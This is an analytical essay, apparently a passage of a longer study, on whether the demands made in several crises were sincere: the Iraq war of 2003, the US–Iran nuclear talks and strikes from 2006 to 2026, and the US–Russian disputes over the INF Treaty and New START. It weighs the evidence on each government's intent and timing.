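By then Bush's and Blair's public positions were far from their private ones. On 12 March Blair suggested to Bush that they keep seeking a compromise at the UN, though he confirmed that he knew they would not get one. He planned to say afterwards that France had prevented it. The French president, Jacques Chirac, had made it easier to blame France by saying on 10 March that it would vote no "regardless of the circumstances". But in the same interview he had also said that war would become inevitable if the inspectors reported that they could not do their job. On 13 March Bush and Blair discussed withdrawing the resolution on 17 March and giving Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq. The next day Chirac told Blair that France would consider shortening the 120 days it had envisaged for further inspections,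 and Blair replied that "every avenue must be explored".

They carried out that plan. On 16 March Bush, Blair and the Spanish prime minister appealed publicly for a "last chance for peace", and on 17 March Bush issued the ultimatum. Earlier in the month Straw had told the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, that if Saddam did what the Council demanded "he could stay", but now Iraq could no longer prevent the war by disarming. The invasion began on 20 March.

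The demand had changed twice after Iraq made concessions. The first change, in September 2002, was defensible because Iraq had obstructed inspectors before and might do so again under weak rules. The second is much harder to defend as a way to secure disarmament. Between the two changes, the United States and Britain could fairly say that partial cooperation was not enough, since Resolution 1441 required immediate and active cooperation. But they stopped the inspections while cooperation was improving.

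The Iraq Inquiry concluded that Britain joined the invasion before peaceful options for disarmament had been exhausted, and that war was not a last resort. It did not find that more time would certainly have produced a peaceful settlement. It found that the British government had presented the intelligence with more certainty than its limitations justified. These findings concern British decisions, and the Inquiry's evidence about American thinking comes largely from what Americans told their British counterparts.

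### Reasons to distrust Iraq

Iraq's past conduct justified much of the suspicion. The government had concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors learned of this concealed work only after a family quarrel led Saddam's son-in-law to defect. They also cite the Iraq Survey Group, which found after the invasion that Iraq had planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended. A clean report from Blix might therefore have led to the lifting of sanctions and, some years later, to new weapons.

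The threat of force also got inspectors back into Iraq after years of diplomacy had failed. Iraq had kept them out for almost four years, then agreed to admit them four days after Bush's speech at the UN. At the July meeting John Scarlett, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, had predicted that Saddam would give way only when he believed the threat was real. Governments that opposed an invasion, including France, Germany and Russia, wanted the inspections to continue, but they were relying on pressure from an American-led army of about 250,000.

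Straw told Annan that military considerations should not dictate policy, but that the military build-up "could not be maintained for ever". American commanders also feared that delay would give Iraq time to prepare and would cost lives. A sincere government might have set a deadline for the same reasons, but it would still have had to explain why the deadline fell in March when the inspectors had asked for months more.

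At the end of December, Straw had proposed a "plan B" of postponing military action, arguing that inspections and the threat of force were together containing Saddam. Robin Cook, who resigned from the cabinet on 17 March, made a similar argument in Parliament. He asked why war was necessary that week, when the inspectors' presence was already preventing Saddam from completing his weapons programme. Blair answered that if the world backed down, other dictators would conclude that it would never enforce its demands. This argument about resolve would have applied to almost any Iraqi response short of complete surrender.

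### Proving that weapons do not exist

Iraq had dismantled its weapons programmes, so a truthful declaration would state that it had no weapons. Officials who were certain the weapons existed would treat that declaration as a lie, and under Resolution 1441 a false declaration was part of a material breach. The demand for access was fair by Malhotra's test, which is whether the other side can meet a condition, but the demand to hand over weapons was not. The demand for evidence fell in between. Iraq could produce records and witnesses, and Blix criticised it for belittling the questions, but missing records could not prove that unaccounted-for weapons still existed.

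Inspections that found nothing should have made some observers less sure that Iraq had weapons. In an invented example, an observer is 90% sure that Iraq has weapons and thinks each round of inspections has a 50% chance of finding them if they exist. After one round that finds nothing, the observer should be about 82% sure, and after three rounds about 53%. A second observer, also 90% sure at the start, thinks Iraq hides weapons so well that each round has only a 5% chance of finding them. This observer should still be about 89% sure after three rounds, and more inspections would do little to change that.

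American intelligence agencies were close to the second position. According to Coe and Vaynman, the agencies based their conclusion that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons almost entirely on presumption, reasoning that a country so skilled at concealment would leave little evidence. The Inquiry found that in Britain neither the Joint Intelligence Committee nor policymakers ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no weapons left. Blair told Parliament that the idea was "palpably absurd".

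Blix was less sure that Iraq had the weapons, and told Blair on 20 February that it would be "paradoxical and absurd" if 250,000 troops invaded and found very little. Blair replied that the intelligence was clear. He probably believed this, since he had told Bush in December that he was cautiously optimistic that inspectors would find proof. But that does not settle whether he would have accepted any peaceful outcome that left Saddam in power.

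### A "justification of hostility" crisis?

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow described a similar type of crisis in *Between Peace and War* (1981). In a "justification of hostility" crisis, leaders decide on war first and then use the crisis to win support for it. They seize on a provocation and make demands they expect the other side to reject. They defend the demands by appealing to accepted international principles, while hiding or playing down their real aims. They then present the rejection as the reason for war. Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia in July 1914 is a standard example. Lebow contrasted this with brinkmanship, in which a government challenges a rival hoping it will back down without a fight.

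American conduct fits the first type fairly well. Bush had adopted regime change as his policy long before Resolution 1441, though the public case rested on UN resolutions about disarmament. Dearlove heard twice that Washington meant to set terms that Iraq could not meet, and Saddam was very unlikely to accept the final demand.

The case fits less well in other respects. The United States had always been open about wanting Saddam gone, and Iraq had nothing to do with the attacks of 11 September 2001 that made war politically possible. Most importantly, Iraq let the inspectors in rather than giving the clear refusal that such a crisis requires, so the United States and Britain had to argue that its cooperation was too slow and incomplete.

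The British government was more divided. In early January, Straw still thought a peaceful outcome was more likely than war, and his plan B would have kept the pressure on Iraq without an invasion. His approach was closer to brinkmanship. Blair's position was closer to Bush's, although he worked harder for UN support. He wrote in his memoir that once Britain had gone to the UN and Saddam was in breach, "there was never any way Britain was not going to be with the US". So Iraqi compliance could have kept Britain out of the war only if it changed Bush's mind, and Bush had refused to wait for the inspectors to finish.

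## Enrichment demands and the talks with Iran

Unlike Iraq, which was asked to hand over weapons it did not have, Iran had a uranium enrichment programme, with sites inspectors could visit and centrifuges they could count. In 2006 the United States said it would not join talks about the programme until Iran suspended it.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3–5% and bombs use uranium enriched to about 90%, and the same centrifuges can produce both.

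Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb comes early. Out of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. If we ignore losses, a plant must remove 825 of the other atoms to reach 4%, a typical level for reactor fuel, another 140 to reach 20%, and only 27 more to reach 90%, which is weapons grade. A country with a large stock of reactor fuel is therefore most of the way to bomb material. Suspending enrichment is a useful safeguard during talks because it stops the stock from growing and slows engineers' learning. It was also the most valuable concession Iran could offer, and Washington wanted it before discussing what Iran would get in return.

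### The condition of 2006

Iran had suspended enrichment before, during talks with Britain, France and Germany that began in 2003. It rejected the Europeans' offer in August 2005 and was enriching again by February 2006. On 31 May 2006 Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, announced that the United States would join the talks "as soon as Iran fully and verifiably suspends its enrichment and reprocessing activities". (Reprocessing used fuel extracts plutonium, which, like highly enriched uranium, can be used in bombs.) She noted that the Europeans, the UN Security Council and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had already set the same condition.

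This was a concession by American standards, since Washington had broken off relations with Tehran 26 years earlier. The Carnegie Endowment (2006), a Washington think tank, welcomed it the same day. But the administration could also benefit from a refusal. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A new US bid to contain Iran*, European officials had warned that their diplomacy would probably fail without the Americans, and Washington expected Russia and China to take tough steps if Iran did not comply. In Iran Watch's *Press Conference with Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice* (2006), a reporter asked whether the offer was tied to Russian and Chinese support for sanctions.

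Democracy Now!'s *US Offers Negotiations if Iran Suspends Nuclear Enrichment* reported that Iran called the offer "propaganda", though its foreign minister said the country was willing to talk. There was some room for compromise. Diplomats quoted in DW's *UN Veto Powers, Germany Reach Deal on Iran* suggested that Iran might keep its centrifuges spinning without uranium in them, and Iranian officials hinted that they could accept a small research programme.

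The demand that Iran suspend enrichment meets only some of Malhotra's criteria. Iran could clearly meet the condition, and it could restart its centrifuges if the talks failed. But under a suspension with no end date, Iran would give something up every month while the other governments gave up nothing, so they would have little reason to hurry. Iran believed this had already happened between 2003 and 2005.

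### What Iran built in the meantime

In the spring of 2006 Iran was enriching uranium with a single chain of 164 centrifuges. By the IAEA's counts, it had about 3,000 running in November 2007. Two years later it had installed about 8,700, though fewer than half were enriching. By November 2013 it had installed about 19,000, and roughly half were enriching.

The growth does not prove that the condition was a mistake, because talks might have protected the programme. The best evidence for this possibility comes from Hassan Rouhani, who led Iran's negotiators from 2003 to 2005. He told an Iranian council that while his team was talking to the Europeans, Iran was installing equipment at Isfahan, where it converts uranium into the gas that centrifuges use, and that the calm had helped it finish the work. Ford and Feith's warning that talks can be used to gain time fits this case well. But Rouhani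 was defending himself to hardliners who thought he had conceded too much, so he had reason to exaggerate. His account also suggests that a suspension protects the other side only from the activities it covers.

Iran's refusal also helped the United States build a coalition. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006 and added more over the next four years. If American diplomats had negotiated with Iran in 2006 while it was still enriching uranium, Russia and China might have seen less reason to vote for sanctions.

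The condition, however, could stop centrifuges only if Iran accepted it. It kept American diplomats out of the talks while the programme grew from one chain of centrifuges to thousands of machines. Defenders of the condition therefore have to show either that talks would have made the programme grow even faster or, more plausibly, that talks would have prevented the sanctions that later gave Iran a reason to bargain.

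### The agreements of 2013 and 2015

The United States gave up two demands, several years apart: that Iran suspend enrichment before talks, and that it end up with no enrichment. President Bush made an exception to the first in July 2008 by sending a senior diplomat to one meeting, and President Obama dropped it in 2009.

Dropping the first demand did not lead to a quick agreement. Just before the 2009 Geneva talks, NIAC (2009), an Iranian-American advocacy group, observed that neither side had set a formal precondition but that both had set implicit ones. Iran refused to discuss its nuclear programme, and it was politically impossible for the Western governments to leave it out. NIAC predicted more sanctions and more enrichment, and both followed over the next four years.

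American officials relaxed the second demand in secret talks in Oman, indicating that they might accept limited enrichment. By then sanctions had cut deeply into Iran's oil exports, and in June 2013 Iranians elected Rouhani president on a promise to get the sanctions eased. On 24 November Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) reached an interim deal. Iran agreed to stop enriching above 5%, dilute or convert its 20%-enriched uranium, install no more centrifuges and let inspectors into its enrichment plants daily. In return it received sanctions relief that American officials valued at about $7 billion.

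This gave the six powers much of the protection that the 2006 condition was meant to provide, because the programme barely advanced during the 20 months of further talks. Unlike under the 2006 condition, Iran was paid for the pause and could keep enriching at a low level.

The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023* (2023) says the final agreement of 14 July 2015 "limited Iran's nuclear program and enhanced monitoring in exchange for relief from nuclear sanctions". Iran cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,100 and used 5,060 of them for enrichment. It capped enrichment at 3.67% and its stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. American officials estimated that Iran would now need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months.

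Dropping the preconditions was probably necessary for the agreement, since Iran had refused both for years. It was clearly not sufficient, and nobody can say whether Iran would have accepted similar limits in 2006, before the worst of the sanctions. The delay led to a larger concession on enrichment. In 2006 Iranian officials had hinted at a small number of research centrifuges, and in 2015 the six powers accepted more than 5,000, although under much closer inspection than Iran had offered earlier.

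### The twelve demands

President Trump withdrew from the agreement on 8 May 2018. He objected, among other things, that some of its limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. On 21 May his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed twelve demands.

Iran was to account fully for its past weapons research, stop all enrichment, close its heavy-water reactor and give inspectors access to any site in the country. It was also to stop developing missiles that could carry nuclear weapons and to release American and allied prisoners. The remaining demands concerned the region and included ending support for Hezbollah, Hamas, the Houthis in Yemen and the Taliban, withdrawing from Syria, letting Iraq disarm its Shia militias, and no longer threatening Israel and other neighbours.

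In return, Pompeo offered an end to the main sanctions, full diplomatic relations and access to technology, but only after the United States had seen lasting changes in Iranian policy. These conditions applied to relief, not to a meeting. In June 2019 Pompeo said that Washington would talk without preconditions, and Iran replied that the United States must first return to the agreement it had left.

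Pompeo said the list was long because of Iran's behaviour. A government may also open by asking for more than it expects to get. But the United States was asking Iran to give up its nuclear programme, its missiles and its allies before receiving anything lasting, and Washington had just abandoned a deal whose limits Iran was keeping, according to the IAEA. Even an Iranian leader who wanted to accept would have had to explain why the next US president would honour the new bargain. Iran stayed within the old limits for about another year, then began to exceed them, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

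### The Libyan precedent

Governments in Iran's position have reason to study Libya. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American and British teams removed the nuclear equipment within months. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

In 2011 Gaddafi's forces tried to crush an uprising, and the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO aircraft bombed his army, his government fell in August, and rebels killed him in October. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had already contrasted Iran with Libya in March, saying that Gaddafi had packed up his nuclear facilities and shipped them to the West. North Korea's foreign ministry called the Libyan bargain a trick to disarm the country before attacking it.

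The record doesn't support the charge that Gaddafi was tricked into disarming. Nobody in 2003 foresaw the uprising, and he enjoyed more than seven years of better relations. His programme was also far from producing a bomb, with much of the equipment still in boxes, so keeping it might not have protected him. But the case is troubling even if everyone was sincere in 2003. It illustrates Fearon's commitment problem, because the governments that accepted Libya's disarmament could not bind their successors, or even themselves, in circumstances that nobody had imagined. Governments can restore sanctions in weeks and send aircraft in days, but a dismantled programme takes years to rebuild.

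Some of those demanding disarmament have themselves compared Iran to Libya. In April 2025, days before American talks with Iran began, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he would welcome a "Libyan-style" agreement in which Americans went in and destroyed Iran's facilities. An Iranian official hearing this would almost certainly remember that Gaddafi was overthrown and killed after he agreed to disarm.

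### Talks and strikes, 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Trump wrote to Khamenei proposing negotiations and setting a 60-day deadline. Oman mediated five rounds of talks between 12 April and 23 May. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, led the talks.

The American position changed during the talks. In April Witkoff suggested in an interview that Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67%, then said the next day that it must eliminate enrichment. In May he said, "We cannot allow even 1% of an enrichment capability" (quoted in Deccan Herald's *Iran Nuclear Talks*). Yet a later American proposal reportedly allowed some enrichment until a regional plant could supply Iran's fuel. On 9 June Iran rejected the proposal and promised a counteroffer.

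Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations and two days before a sixth round of talks was due in Oman. American aircraft bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 21 June, and Trump announced a ceasefire three days later. 860 AM The Answer's *Long, fraught timeline of Iran nuclear tensions* records that the United Nations reimposed sanctions in September, after France, Germany and Britain declared that Iran was violating the 2015 deal.

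Talks resumed in Oman on 6 February 2026 as a large American fleet gathered in the region. *Trump confirms more talks with Iran as Tehran stands firm* (Ebrahim and Salem, 2026) reports that Trump called them "very good". Two days later Araghchi repeated Iran's refusal: "Zero enrichment can never be accepted by us." The National's *Araghchi insists Iran's right to nuclear enrichment is non-negotiable* (2026) reports that he described enrichment as a matter of "independence and dignity" and said continuing sanctions and military activity made him doubt American intentions.

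By the third meeting, in Geneva on 26 February, the positions were still far apart. i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment* summarised reports from American newspapers on both sides' terms:

| Issue | American demand | Reported Iranian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | None, except perhaps very low-level work for medical purposes | Most nuclear activity suspended for three to five years, then a regional consortium; 1.5% for medical research |
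| Existing uranium | Hand it to the United States | Dilute about 400 kg in phases |
| Main sites | Dismantle Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan | IAEA access at every stage |
| Duration | Permanent | Suspension is temporary |

The Omani mediator announced "significant progress" and said that technical talks would follow in Vienna the next week. However, according to KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026), Iranian state television reported during the meeting that Iran would keep enriching and would not send its uranium abroad. On Saturday 28 February, two days before the Vienna talks were due to start, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing Khamenei.

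### Intent and timing

Trump repeatedly and publicly threatened force and set deadlines, so Iran could not say that it had no warning. When Israel struck in June 2025, he pointed out that the 60-day deadline had just run out. On February 20, 2026, he gave Iran about ten days, and the attack came eight days later.

The demand for zero enrichment also had real supporters. In May 2025 more than 50 senators and 170 members of the House urged Trump to reject any deal that let Iran enrich, and Israel's government wanted the same. Some arms control experts warned that the demand could prevent a deal. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, quoted in Deccan Herald, said that if Trump insisted on it, "there's not going to be a deal". Her prediction does not show that the demand was insincere, because a government can sincerely want something that its rival will never grant. Washington's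 occasional flexibility also suggests that it did not choose the demand only to be refused.

Evidence that the talks themselves were a cover is thinner. After the attack of June 2025, unnamed Israeli officials told reporters that Washington had approved it in advance and had only pretended to object, to keep Iran off guard. American officials did not confirm this, and the Israelis had reasons to overstate American support. Witkoff said after the February 2026 talks that Iran's negotiators had opened by insisting on their right to enrich and had boasted that their uranium was enough for 11 bombs. The Omani mediator, however, said Iran had offered to keep no stockpile of enriched uranium and to accept full inspection. Some outside experts thought the American team had misunderstood Iran's proposal. The accounts of the Iran talks come mostly from participants defending their own conduct, whereas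 for Iraq, a British record of July 2002 shows what officials were saying in private.

The rest is inferred from the timing of the attacks. Twice in nine months, an attack came two days before a scheduled meeting. A government using talks as cover would leave the meeting scheduled, but so might one that had sincerely lost hope in talks and wanted its attack to be a surprise. The timing is therefore better evidence that Washington had stopped expecting a deal by late February than that it had never wanted one. The June 2025 timing is even weaker evidence of American aims, because Israel struck first and had its own reasons to stop an agreement it disliked.

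Iran's conduct raises a similar doubt. It could have been prolonging the talks to delay an attack, and its officials took a harder line at home than abroad. Delay was also risky for the other side because, by the atom count above, bringing Iran's 60% uranium to weapons grade meant removing only about four more atoms from each original thousand. But the strikes of 2025 had badly damaged the plants that would do this, and outsiders did not know how much remained.

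### From the memorandum to December 2026

The war did not produce the terms that Washington had demanded in February. On 6 March Trump said he would accept only "unconditional surrender", but a ceasefire followed in April, and on 17 June he and the Iranian president signed a memorandum. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that it required Iran at minimum to dilute its enriched uranium, and that it waived American sanctions without permanently ending them. The dilution would take place inside Iran under IAEA supervision, while the two sides spent 60 days negotiating a permanent agreement.

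*US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (Today.Az, 2026) quotes a senior American official calling the dilution clause "a major, major win". The clause closely resembled what Iran had reportedly been ready to offer in Geneva. If those reports were accurate, Washington attacked in February and then accepted a similar minimum commitment on the stockpile in June. The comparison has limits, since the clause set only a minimum and the June deal also covered the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the Gulf's oil and which Iran had closed during the war.

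The two sides were exchanging strikes again by late June, and the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait. Araghchi later cited the collapse as a reason to demand firm guarantees, asking what an agreement was worth if it could fall apart in months. In the same remarks, reported in Báo Mới's *Iran 'vạch lằn ranh đỏ', Mỹ cảnh báo*, he ruled out sending the uranium abroad and said the June memorandum was no longer on the table. He did not mention Iran's part in the breakdown, but his suspicion is easy to understand after two attacks on Iran during talks. Iran had also threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources* carried the judgement in May that the strikes might have ruined the chance of an effective nuclear deal for years.

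Iran now sets a precondition of its own. Under what Araghchi calls the "two-day plan", the United States would first lift its naval blockade and sanctions, and Iran would reopen the strait within 48 hours. Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi* reported that Iran had earlier proposed seven days and presented the shorter period as a sign of good faith. Washington would still have to give up its main means of pressure first, and it has its own reasons for distrust after the attacks on shipping in July.

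By late November the talks had stalled over the uranium stockpile, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). On 1 December Trump said, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer," and accused Iran of failing to keep its commitments, as quoted in National Herald's *Trump says US no longer seeks agreement with Iran amid rising tensions*. Two days later Vice President JD Vance met Emirati and Qatari officials at the White House to discuss Iran. They reached no significant agreement, but messages to Tehran were still passing through Abu Dhabi and Doha, officials said in News' *Vance meets UAE and Qatari officials as Iran diplomatic contacts continue* (2026).

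## Conditions on extending US-Russian nuclear treaties

Five months after leaving the nuclear agreement with Iran, Trump said he would also leave the INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev had signed in 1987. He told reporters at a Nevada airport on 20 October 2018 that Russia had been violating it for years and that "we're going to terminate the agreement". He added a condition only when a reporter returned to the subject, and it included China, which had never been a party to the treaty. In the transcript, *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters in Elko, Nevada* (Trump, 2018), he says the United States will develop the banned missiles "unless Russia comes to us, and China comes to us" and all three agree not to develop them.

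### The end of the INF Treaty

The complaint about Russia concerned the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. The treaty's ban on such missiles began at a range of 500 kilometres, but a country could test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* says that Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied this and replied that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire offensive missiles.

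| Date | United States and NATO | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2018 | Trump announces withdrawal | Denies any violation |
| 4 December 2018 | Pompeo gives Russia 60 days to comply | Calls the accusation a pretext |
| 15 January 2019 | Demands in Geneva that Russia dismantle the missile | Repeats its denial |
| 23 January 2019 | The United States and most allies stay away from the display | Shows a launcher and a missile container |
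| 1–2 February 2019 | Suspends its obligations and gives six months' notice | Announces a new missile of its own |
| 2 August 2019 | Leaves the treaty | Promises not to deploy such missiles first |

The Trump administration had planned to give notice in early December. After Trump met the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, it agreed to wait two months, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. INF Treaty Termination Strategy Falls Short* (2018). The White House said that to comply, Russia would have to destroy all the violating missiles, their launchers and associated equipment.

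Russia instead offered to display the missile, the 9M729. A general told foreign attachés and journalists near Moscow that its range was 480 kilometres, just inside the limit. TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers* described a launcher armed with four of the missiles. However, Topychkanov and Davis write in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament* that it is unclear whether the launcher or the container held a missile.

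Andrea Thompson, the chief American negotiator, compared the display to judging how far a car can go by looking at it, Defense Daily reported. She said Washington had given Moscow a plan for a verifiable test of the missile's range. RFE/RL's *U.S. Official Accuses Russia Of Stonewalling On Missile Treaty Demands* reports that Moscow made a counter-proposal in which Russian officials would choose the missile and the fuel. A cheating state could have staged the display or that test as easily as a compliant one, so neither offer was strong evidence of compliance. A jointly controlled test would have been stronger evidence, and it need not have revealed much beyond the range Moscow had already announced.

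### A demand made after the decision

The 60-day demand is weak evidence about whether Washington wanted to stay in the treaty. The allies had asked for the delay, and granting it only meant waiting two months, during which Washington had no banned missile ready to deploy anyway. A government determined to leave would have agreed almost as readily as one that hoped to stay. Suppose, for illustration, that a government determined to leave would issue such a demand 90% of the time, and one that hoped to stay would do so 95% of the time. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that Washington hoped to stay would then raise it only to about 51%.

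The decision to withdraw from the INF Treaty, rather than only suspend it, is better evidence of US motives. Treaty law lets a party suspend its obligations when another party is in material breach. Anderson (2018), in *What's Happening with the INF Treaty?*, points out that suspension alone would have let the United States build intermediate-range missiles for as long as Russia violated the treaty, and a later president could have restored it. Withdrawal let the United States build them even if Russia complied, an option it wanted mainly because of China. Anderson concludes that the United States used the Russian violations to pursue wider aims as much as it was motivated by them.

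Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty* (Reif, 2018) quotes Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, in Moscow calling the treaty "outmoded" and complaining that other countries ignored it. Russia could not have removed either objection by scrapping the 9M729. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon asked for nearly $100 million before the withdrawal took effect to develop three missiles that would exceed the treaty's limits. The Pentagon tested a ground-launched cruise missile on 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended.

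American officials, however, had been raising the grievance with Moscow since 2013, under Obama, years before the decision to withdraw. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) attributes the withdrawal to Russian cheating, though as a former senior Pentagon official he is not a neutral witness. NATO's foreign ministers, including those whose governments wanted to keep the treaty, also endorsed the finding that Russia had breached it.

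Moscow could have tested the American demand by accepting it, as Gorbachev did with the zero option. Washington would then have had to explain to its allies why the treaty must still end. Pompeo made acceptance harder by also asking Russia to admit its violations. Trump's announcement made accepting the demand less attractive, because Russia might have destroyed its missiles and still lost the treaty.

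Neither government made much use of diplomacy. Under Trump, American and Russian officials had met only twice at working level to discuss the dispute, and the treaty's commission for such disputes last met in December 2017. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recommends using such commissions early and in private, before public accusations become settled policy. Patience had worked in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which Moscow eventually tore down.

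After the treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region where the United States had none, and Putin invited NATO to do the same. NATO refused because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729 missile. If NATO was right, the offer would have preserved a Russian advantage. France still thought the proposal was worth discussing.

### New START in 2020

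That left New START, signed in 2010, as the only treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It would expire in February 2021 unless both governments agreed to extend it, for up to five years.

Russia was the first to hint at conditions. The United States had converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers to non-nuclear use, and Russia complained that it could not verify that the conversions were irreversible. In 2019 its diplomats indicated that Washington should deal with this before any extension. That December Putin dropped the condition and offered to extend the treaty at once.

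The United States set its conditions later and asked for much more. Marshall Billingslea, who became Trump's arms control envoy in the spring of 2020, wanted China in the talks, limits on warheads of every type, and stronger verification. When he met the Russians in Vienna that June, his team put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs. By September he was asking only that China join a later agreement, but even if Russia accepted all his terms, Trump would consider only a short extension. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were "no grounds for making any deal" on that basis.

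In October Putin proposed a one-year extension without conditions, which the White House called a non-starter. Four days later Russia offered to freeze its total number of warheads during the extension if the United States did the same and asked for nothing more. Washington welcomed the freeze but wanted to verify it. New START inspectors could count the warheads on a deployed missile, but neither country had ever let the other count all the warheads it had in storage. Moscow would not add such checks, and the talks stalled.

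Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, 16 days before New START was due to expire. He and Putin extended the treaty for the full five years without conditions.

Kimball (2020), in *Trump’s Disingenuous Disarmament Diplomacy*, judged the American strategy "probably designed to run out the clock". He noted that Washington had not asked for changes to the verification rules before Billingslea arrived in May 2020. Billingslea had also said that the United States would be "extremely happy" to continue without the treaty's limits, and that it would put warheads back on its missiles. If he really was content to lose the limits, his demands are less likely to have been sincere, but a negotiator who wanted concessions would also have good reason to say this.

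Billingslea may instead have been using the deadline to get a better treaty. He argued that cutting American weapons programmes during a negotiation would hand the initiative to Moscow or Beijing. The limit on all warheads served a real American interest, since by independent estimates Russia had nearly 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons and the United States only a couple of hundred. The pressure also seems to have partly worked, because Russia offered a freeze on all warheads, which was more than it had offered before.

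In *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, Woolf (2020) doubts that building up arms reliably brings agreement. In 1969 the Senate came within one vote of cutting off funds for the American Safeguard system, so Moscow may not have thought it much of a bargaining chip, though analysts often credit it for the 1972 limits on missile defence. American defence spending rose by 34% between 1981 and 1986, but the talks on long-range weapons, which took nine years in all, made no progress while budgets were rising. Woolf concedes that the United States did negotiate from strength in 1993, when Russia was in severe financial trouble.

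The leverage reading explains the October exchange better, since a government that only wanted the treaty to lapse had no need to soften its terms on China or take up the freeze. The refusal of an unconditional one-year extension is harder to explain as leverage, because the extra year would have given negotiators time to work out verification. But it would also have removed the deadline, and Trump was two and a half weeks from an election.

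### China's condition

Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports that China says it will not enter arms control talks while its arsenal remains far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In practice, the two larger powers would have to make deep cuts first. In July 2020 a senior Chinese diplomat, Fu Cong, said that China would join the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen.

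According to estimates in the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), the Chinese arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. The United States keeps about 3,700 in its military stockpile, so matching China would mean giving up roughly 84% of them. It could not safely do this while Russia kept more than 4,000. The condition therefore does badly on Malhotra's leverage criterion, because the United States would enter talks having already given up most of what it could trade.

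China's condition has also changed. In 1982 China told the United Nations that other nuclear powers should join in disarmament once the two superpowers had halved their arsenals. Both have since cut theirs by far more than half. China now asks for "drastic" reductions without giving a number, so it can always say that the United States and Russia have not met the condition.

China nevertheless has a genuine reason to be wary. The trade-off between transparency and security is worse for a small nuclear force, because an attacker might hope to destroy all of it. This argument was stronger when China had 200 warheads, and it will weaken further if China's build-up continues. Trachtenberg thinks the build-up serves China's wish to displace the United States. If so, no American cut would bring Beijing to an agreement.

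American invitations to China may not have been meant to succeed either. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, writes that recent administrations proposed terms they knew Beijing would reject, but that were good enough to win support in Washington for spending on new weapons. He suggests testing China's willingness to negotiate by offering to limit American missile interceptors in exchange for limits on missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres. This would address Beijing's stated fear of American missile defences.

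### Russia's suspension and the treaty's expiry

On-site inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred inspections, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russian participation in the treaty while promising to respect its limits. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies were trying to defeat it in Ukraine. He also accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. The attacks were a serious security concern, but they began in December 2022, four months after Russia barred the inspectors.

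Russia now said it would return only if the United States abandoned its hostile policy, above all in Ukraine, and future limits took account of British and French weapons. In June 2023 the Biden administration offered to discuss nuclear risks without preconditions and without waiting to settle other disputes. Moscow refused to discuss nuclear risks separately. Weisiger suggests that some Russian officials would rather save arms control for bargaining over Ukraine. The refusal is consistent with that, but also with genuine anger about the war.

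In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same and, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026), did not upset the balance, in particular by building up its missile defences. Trump called the idea good but never formally answered it. The offer involved no inspections, and Moscow would have given up little, since the United States could probably have added warheads to its missiles faster than Russia could. It would also have limited American forces while China's grew.

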